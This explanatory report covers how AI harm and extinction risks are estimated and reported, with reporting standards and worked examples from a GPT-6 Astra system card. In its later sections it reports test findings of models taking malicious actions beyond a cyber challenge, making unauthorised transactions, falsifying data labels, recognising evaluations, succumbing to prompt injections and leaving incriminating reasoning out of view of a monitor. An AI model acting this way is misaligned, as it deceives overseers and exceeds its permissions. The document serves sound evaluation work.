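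Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. These figures cover every cause, including nuclear war. For extinction caused by AI alone, the medians were about 3% and 0.38%.

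### Turning a decade into a year

If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years converts to a yearly chance of

1 − (1 − 0.10)^(1/10) ≈ 1.05%

Dividing the 10% by ten gives 1%, which is close enough for most purposes. The assumption of constant risk matters much more than the error in this approximation. The table shows three ways to reach the same 10%.

| Pattern of risk | First year | First five years | Tenth year |
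|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.05% | 5.1% | 1.05% |
| Doubles every year | 0.01% | 0.3% | 5.1% |
| Halves every year | 5.1% | 9.7% | 0.01% |

Constant risk is a doubtful assumption for AI because its capabilities and use are growing fast. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026) reports that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models "low" and worries that AI might soon improve itself. His estimate therefore fits the second row better than the first, although the doubling is only an illustration. Reading 1.05% as his estimate for the next 12 months would probably overstate the risk he sees in that period, and five years without a disaster would give little reason to relax.

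A 10% chance of extinction over ten years is equivalent to a constant risk of about 1.05% a year, which gives a 65% chance over a century. But the annual risk could fall if researchers learned to control advanced AI, or if the danger came mostly from a single transition. If nearly all the danger lay in one transition during the next decade, the figure for the century would stay close to 10%. Both cases fit the same ten-year estimate, so a forecaster should give separate probabilities for several dates.

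### Do such numbers have any use?

One objection to these estimates is that they have no usable reference class. Humans have never built an AI more capable than themselves, and nobody can count how many civilisations survived doing so. One could use past technologies, extinct species or earlier predictions of doom, but each would lead to a different estimate. Axios takes the researchers' warnings seriously but calls them "impossible to validate or appraise".

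Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that there is little incident data and that companies could exploit the uncertainty to produce conveniently low estimates. But they argue that companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, even if nobody writes it down. Grace and colleagues make a similar point about forecasts, writing that educated guesses "are what we must all rely on".

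The reply is a convincing reason to make estimates, but it doesn't make them accurate. Their usefulness depends on whether a decision would change within the range of plausible answers. British nuclear regulation, for instance, treats a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Extinction would kill everybody, so its yearly probability is also a risk to each person. The table assumes constant risk.

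| Estimate of extinction from AI | Yearly risk to each person |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Tournament experts, 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Hubinger, 10% within a decade | 1 in 95 |

All three are far above the level British regulators would broadly accept from a nuclear plant, and the last two are above the level they would reject outright. Any of these estimates would justify considerable effort to reduce the risk. Whether to stop developing AI is harder to settle, because the estimates differ about 200-fold and AI could also bring large benefits.

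Even the case for effort assumes that the estimates are roughly right. If the format of the question affected experts' answers as much as it affected the college graduates' answers, the experts' figures could fall well below both British limits. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning half of a group of experts to give percentages and the other half to give odds.

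## What should an evaluation report specify?

When evaluators can count harm events, their report should make clear what they counted, among whom, and over how long. No existing standard covers all of this. The guidance for automated cars comes closest, because researchers can divide crashes by miles driven. The standards for AI models mostly cover how to run and score a test, and the reporting laws cover individual incidents.

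### What existing rules require

In 2024, a working group from universities, insurers and the automated-vehicle industry wrote the RAVE checklist, a set of fifteen recommendations for studies that compare the past crashes of automated vehicles with those of human drivers. The recommendations cover validity, transparency and the interpretation of results. Population and exposure are central because the human drivers in the comparison must represent the driving that the automated fleet does. A chatbot developer could adopt much of the checklist by replacing miles with queries. The main obstacle is that nobody publishes figures on chatbot use comparable to the states' estimates of how far people drive.

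*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, is a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat the test relates to, how the evaluators built and graded it, how they drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, what they compared its performance with, and how they interpreted the results. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it because many developers' reports give outsiders too little information to judge an evaluation's quality.

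STREAM concerns what a model can do, and a capability has no exposure window. A developer could meet all 28 criteria without estimating how often anyone would use the capability. That is reasonable for a capability standard, but a model's 60% score on difficult questions about viruses should not be read as a 60% probability of harm.

NIST, the US standards agency, has worked on more general guidance. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices for automated tests of language models. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a later draft with a four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own tests. A hospital could use the method to measure the harm events that matter to its patients. But if two hospitals design different tests, their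 failure rates won't be directly comparable.

NIST's AI 800-3 (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses generalised linear mixed models, a statistical method that can separate variation in question difficulty from other variation in the results. This separation matters when testers repeat prompts. NIST illustrates the method with 22 AI models and three benchmarks, and reports that it often quantifies uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do. However, benchmark questions aren't a random sample of what users ask, so even a precise interval for a benchmark score doesn't apply to production traffic.

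In 2026, NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document on evaluations that leaves the interpretation of results out of scope.

Incident-reporting laws leave a different gap because they produce a count of harms without a denominator. As *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* explains, the EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, cover only a handful of frontier developers and are limited to catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control. None of these laws requires anyone to publish the individual reports.

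California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition clearly specifies the harm, but not a probability or a period. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the reporting deadlines as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but these limit how long a developer can wait to report an incident and don't set a period for counting incidents.

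The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. For each serious incident, a company that signs it has to report the dates, the harm, and the people affected. The company also has to monitor its model after release, but the code doesn't specify how to analyse the data. One company could therefore calculate a rate per query and another a share of users, and both would comply.

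| Document | Population | Exposure | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVE checklist | An automated fleet and comparable human drivers | Distance driven | The past driving under study |
| STREAM | Test questions, with a baseline for comparison | None beyond the test | None |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Benchmark questions | Questions and repeated answers | None |
| EU code, incident reports | The victims or affected group | None | Start and end of the incident |
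| California and New York, incident reports | None | None | Date of the incident |

### The fields a report needs

The table lists eleven fields that would let a reader interpret a rate of harm and convert it into other units. "Incident question" refers to the four-part question that Mengesha and colleagues use. "Inferred" marks a field based on cases such as Tesla's crash data and OpenAI's weekly figures rather than on a requirement in one of these documents.

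| Field | Reason to include it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Harm event and grader | "Misbehaviour" can mean exaggerating success or deleting somebody's data | STREAM, incident question |
| Population and exclusions | A rate for consumer chats may not apply to coding agents | RAVE, incident question |
| Unit | A risk per attempt can look small when the risk over many attempts is large | RAVE |
| Dates | People ask for different things at different times | Incident question, incident-reporting rules |
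| Model version and safeguards | A new filter can change the rate without any change in the model | STREAM |
| Raw numerator and denominator | Readers can check the division and look for missing exposure | Inferred |
| Spread across users | The same total can mean many people harmed once or a few harmed often | Inferred |
| Uncertainty | Two failures in 500 trials are weaker evidence than 200 in 50,000 | STREAM, NIST |
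| Method of extrapolation | A yearly figure based on one week depends on what happens in the other 51 | Inferred |
| Comparison group | "Half as many failures" means little if the older model was unusually bad | RAVE, STREAM |
| Expected volume of use | The total number of harm events depends on it | Inferred |

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra shows how much some of these fields matter. In its simulation of coding tasks, an automated monitor graded misbehaviour from 0 to 4. OpenAI reports that 0.063% of tasks reached severity 3 or higher, which covers acts that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Another 13.62% were at severity 1 or 2, which includes overstating confidence. Astra's misbehaviour rate is therefore about 14% of tasks if everything from severity 1 up is counted, which is more than 200 times the rate for severity 3 and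 higher alone.

A single instruction can also change the result. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, Astra took such actions in 2 of 500 (0.4%). A report that gave only the average, about 6%, would not show the rate under either set of instructions.

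Safeguards can change a comparison as well as a rate. OpenAI tested whether agents would make unauthorised transactions, with and without a policy telling the model when to ask for the user's approval.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% | 5.6 |
| With the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% | 1.7 |

The policy is on by default, so the bottom row better reflects the difference users would notice. The top row is better evidence about the models themselves. Both rows come from adversarial tests, so neither gives the rate in ordinary use.

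The same problem arises when a company sells one model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Using the rate at which Mythos helps with cyberattacks as an estimate for Fable would therefore probably overestimate Fable's rate. Anthropic also acknowledged that the classifiers on the earlier Fable 5.1 would block some harmless requests, so a full account of the safeguards should include how often they wrongly refuse people.

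Model versions change quickly too. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026 and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, eleven weeks later. A figure per deployment-year for GPT-6 Astra is still useful for comparing it with other models, but many of its users will probably have switched to a newer version long before the year is over. Reports also need version dates because their results may be corrected. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the original test.

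#### Choosing the most flattering unit

A list of required fields wouldn't stop a developer from picking the unit that makes its model look safest, because a unit such as "per attempt" can be clear and still make the risk look small. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, tried 1,810 prompt injections on Astra. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material such as a web page to redirect an agent. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, Astra's 8.5% would be equivalent to about 0.6% per attempt.

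OpenAI published the figure for 15 attempts, though a developer could have led with the more flattering 0.6%. The best protection against selective reporting is for developers to name the unit before they see any results, as researchers do when they register a study, and then to publish the rate per query, the risk per user-year and the expected count per deployment-year together. Readers would then see a tiny rate per query beside the large total it produces.

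Regulators could instead fix one unit for each kind of harm. This would make companies easier to compare, but the unit might become a poor choice as people change how they use AI. If users replaced 50 short questions with one request to an agent that works for several hours, the rate of harm per request would probably rise, even if the risk from doing the same work did not change.

### Rewriting "0.01% of cases"

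Suppose a company announces that "harmful responses occur in 0.01% of cases". The word "cases" could mean replies, conversations or users, and "harmful" could mean almost anything. With invented data behind it, a full statement might read:

> Between 1 July and 30 September 2026, version 3 of the chatbot gave dangerous advice about medicines in 125 of 1.25 million replies, or 0.01% (95% interval: 0.007% to 0.013%). The company graded every reply to 5,000 randomly chosen adult consumers, with its normal safety filters on. It left out business customers and coding tools. An automated grader flagged replies and two pharmacists confirmed each one. In a separate check, the grader missed about a fifth of dangerous replies, and these figures do not correct for that. Given the same queries, version 2 gave dangerous advice in 0.02% of replies. The 125 replies went to 60 people, or 1.2% of the sample.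 Over a full year, between 1.2% and 4.8% of users would receive at least one dangerous reply. The company expects 10 million users and 10 billion replies a year, which implies about 1 million dangerous replies per deployment-year (700,000 to 1.3 million). Both yearly estimates assume that the model, its users and their habits stay the same.

The expected count is 0.01% of 10 billion. As with OpenAI's weekly figures, the risk per user-year depends on how often the same people are affected. It is 1.2% if the same people receive dangerous advice every quarter, and 4.8% if different people do each quarter.

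The company couldn't have estimated a user's yearly risk accurately from the average rate alone. Each user receives about 1,000 replies a year, so the formula for independent queries gives a yearly risk of 9.5%, twice the highest figure that fits the data. If everybody faced the same risk, about 123 people in the sample would have received dangerous advice during the quarter, but only 60 did. The clustering also widens the interval, which would have been about 0.008% to 0.012% if the 125 replies had been unrelated.

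None of these figures is an injury rate. To estimate one, the company would have to find out how many people followed the advice and what happened to them.

#### Too many numbers, or too much precision

This statement is much longer than the original claim, and a reader who sees 0.01%, 1.2%, 4.8% and 1 million may remember the wrong figure. Heise, for example, mixed up OpenAI's percentages for users and messages, though the two percentages' different definitions of suicide risk made that mistake easier. A company can reduce the confusion by using the same harm event for every figure and starting with the figure its readers need. A user needs the yearly risk, which is up to about 5 in 100. A regulator responsible for the whole country may care more about the million replies. The other figures can go in a table underneath.

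Publishing only the 0.01% would be simpler, but readers would have to convert it themselves. Many would multiply it by the number of users and conclude that 1,000 people a year receive dangerous advice, when the true number in this example is between 120,000 and 480,000.

Exact-looking figures can also give readers too much confidence. The interval of 0.007% to 0.013% covers only sampling error. If the grader misses a fifth of dangerous replies, the real rate is about 0.0125%, and a change in who uses the chatbot could move it further. Companies should therefore round their estimates and say which errors the interval leaves out. If a company doesn't know how harm is spread across its users, it should write "unknown" in that field so that readers know not to trust a precise risk per user-year.

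#### Keeping the volume of use secret

Companies may not want competitors to know how many queries they handle. If a report gives both the expected number of dangerous replies and their rate, anyone can calculate the total volume by dividing the number by the rate, even if the report omits it. For example, one million dangerous replies at a rate of 0.01% means 10 billion replies in total.

A company with this concern could still publish the rate and the risk per user-year, neither of which reveals how many users it has. It could give the yearly count as a wide range, such as "between 300,000 and 3 million", and show the exact volume to an auditor in confidence. Several developers already share many details of their evaluations with outside organisations such as national AI safety institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025).

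A company that has already announced its usage figures to investors or the public will also find it harder to justify leaving them out of a safety report as too sensitive. OpenAI has published the number of people who use ChatGPT each week, and Waymo publishes its mileage for each city.

### Two rates from the GPT-6 Astra system card

The GPT-6 Astra card includes rates from several evaluators. The table compares two of these rates against the list. One is OpenAI's own rate of serious misbehaviour in simulated coding tasks. The other is from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models and counted how often it falsified data labels.

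| Field | OpenAI, coding tasks | Apollo Research, false labels |
|---|---|---|
| Harm event | Acts that a reasonable user would strongly object to | Falsified data labels |
| Grader | Automated monitor | Not stated |
| Population | OpenAI employees' tasks with recoverable files and at least one tool call | One simulated task |
| Unit | Final turn of a task | Run |
| Dates | Not stated | Three days of testing, dates not stated |
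| Version and safeguards | GPT-6 Astra with the normal Codex software and instructions | A near-final version |
| Counts | 34 of 54,218 | 17 of 10,000 |
| Spread across users | Not stated | Does not apply |
| Uncertainty | No interval in the text | No interval in the text |
| Extrapolation | A signal about risk inside OpenAI | Apollo warns against drawing conclusions about alignment |
| Comparison | GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks, 73 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 36 of 100 |
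| Expected volume | Not stated | Does not apply |

OpenAI specifies the harm event, population, counts and comparison group well. It doesn't give a confidence interval, but readers can calculate one from the counts. If the tasks were independent, 34 events in 54,218 tasks would be compatible with a true rate between about 0.04% and 0.09%. The uncertainty may be larger because one employee could have supplied many similar tasks.

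The 0.063% figure is the risk for one turn, though it is easy to misread as the risk for a whole task. OpenAI kept the earlier part of each task fixed and had the model produce only the final turn. If a task had ten turns with the same independent risk, the chance of at least one serious flag would be about 0.6%. Readers can calculate that 100,000 turns like these would produce about 63 flags, but without an expected volume, nobody outside the company can tell whether to expect a few flags a year or several a day.

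A more difficult problem is that the monitor may have missed a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's. It judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found elsewhere in the card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. This would explain the whole drop from 73 flags to 34 only if the monitor caught less than half as large a share of Astra's serious acts as of Sol's, such as 37% compared with 80%. That seems unlikely, because OpenAI's tests indicate that many severe acts are obvious from the actions alone. But the true improvement could well be smaller than 53%, and publishing the monitor's error rate for each model would help to show how much smaller.

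The simulation was also not perfectly realistic. When OpenAI showed another model the real and simulated versions of a task and asked which was real, the model chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time. If the two were indistinguishable, that figure would be about 50%.

Although Apollo ran Sol only 100 times, the two models almost certainly behaved differently on its task. Allowing for chance, Astra's rate was between about 0.1% and 0.3%, and Sol's was between 27% and 46%. Apollo also ran Astra 20,000 times with prompts that explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, and found no false labels. By the rule of three, the rate for that version of the task is below 0.015%. This result is very weak evidence about other tasks, because all 20,000 runs used the same scenario.

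In Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned. More runs would narrow the interval around 0.17%, but they wouldn't show how Astra behaves when it believes the work is real.
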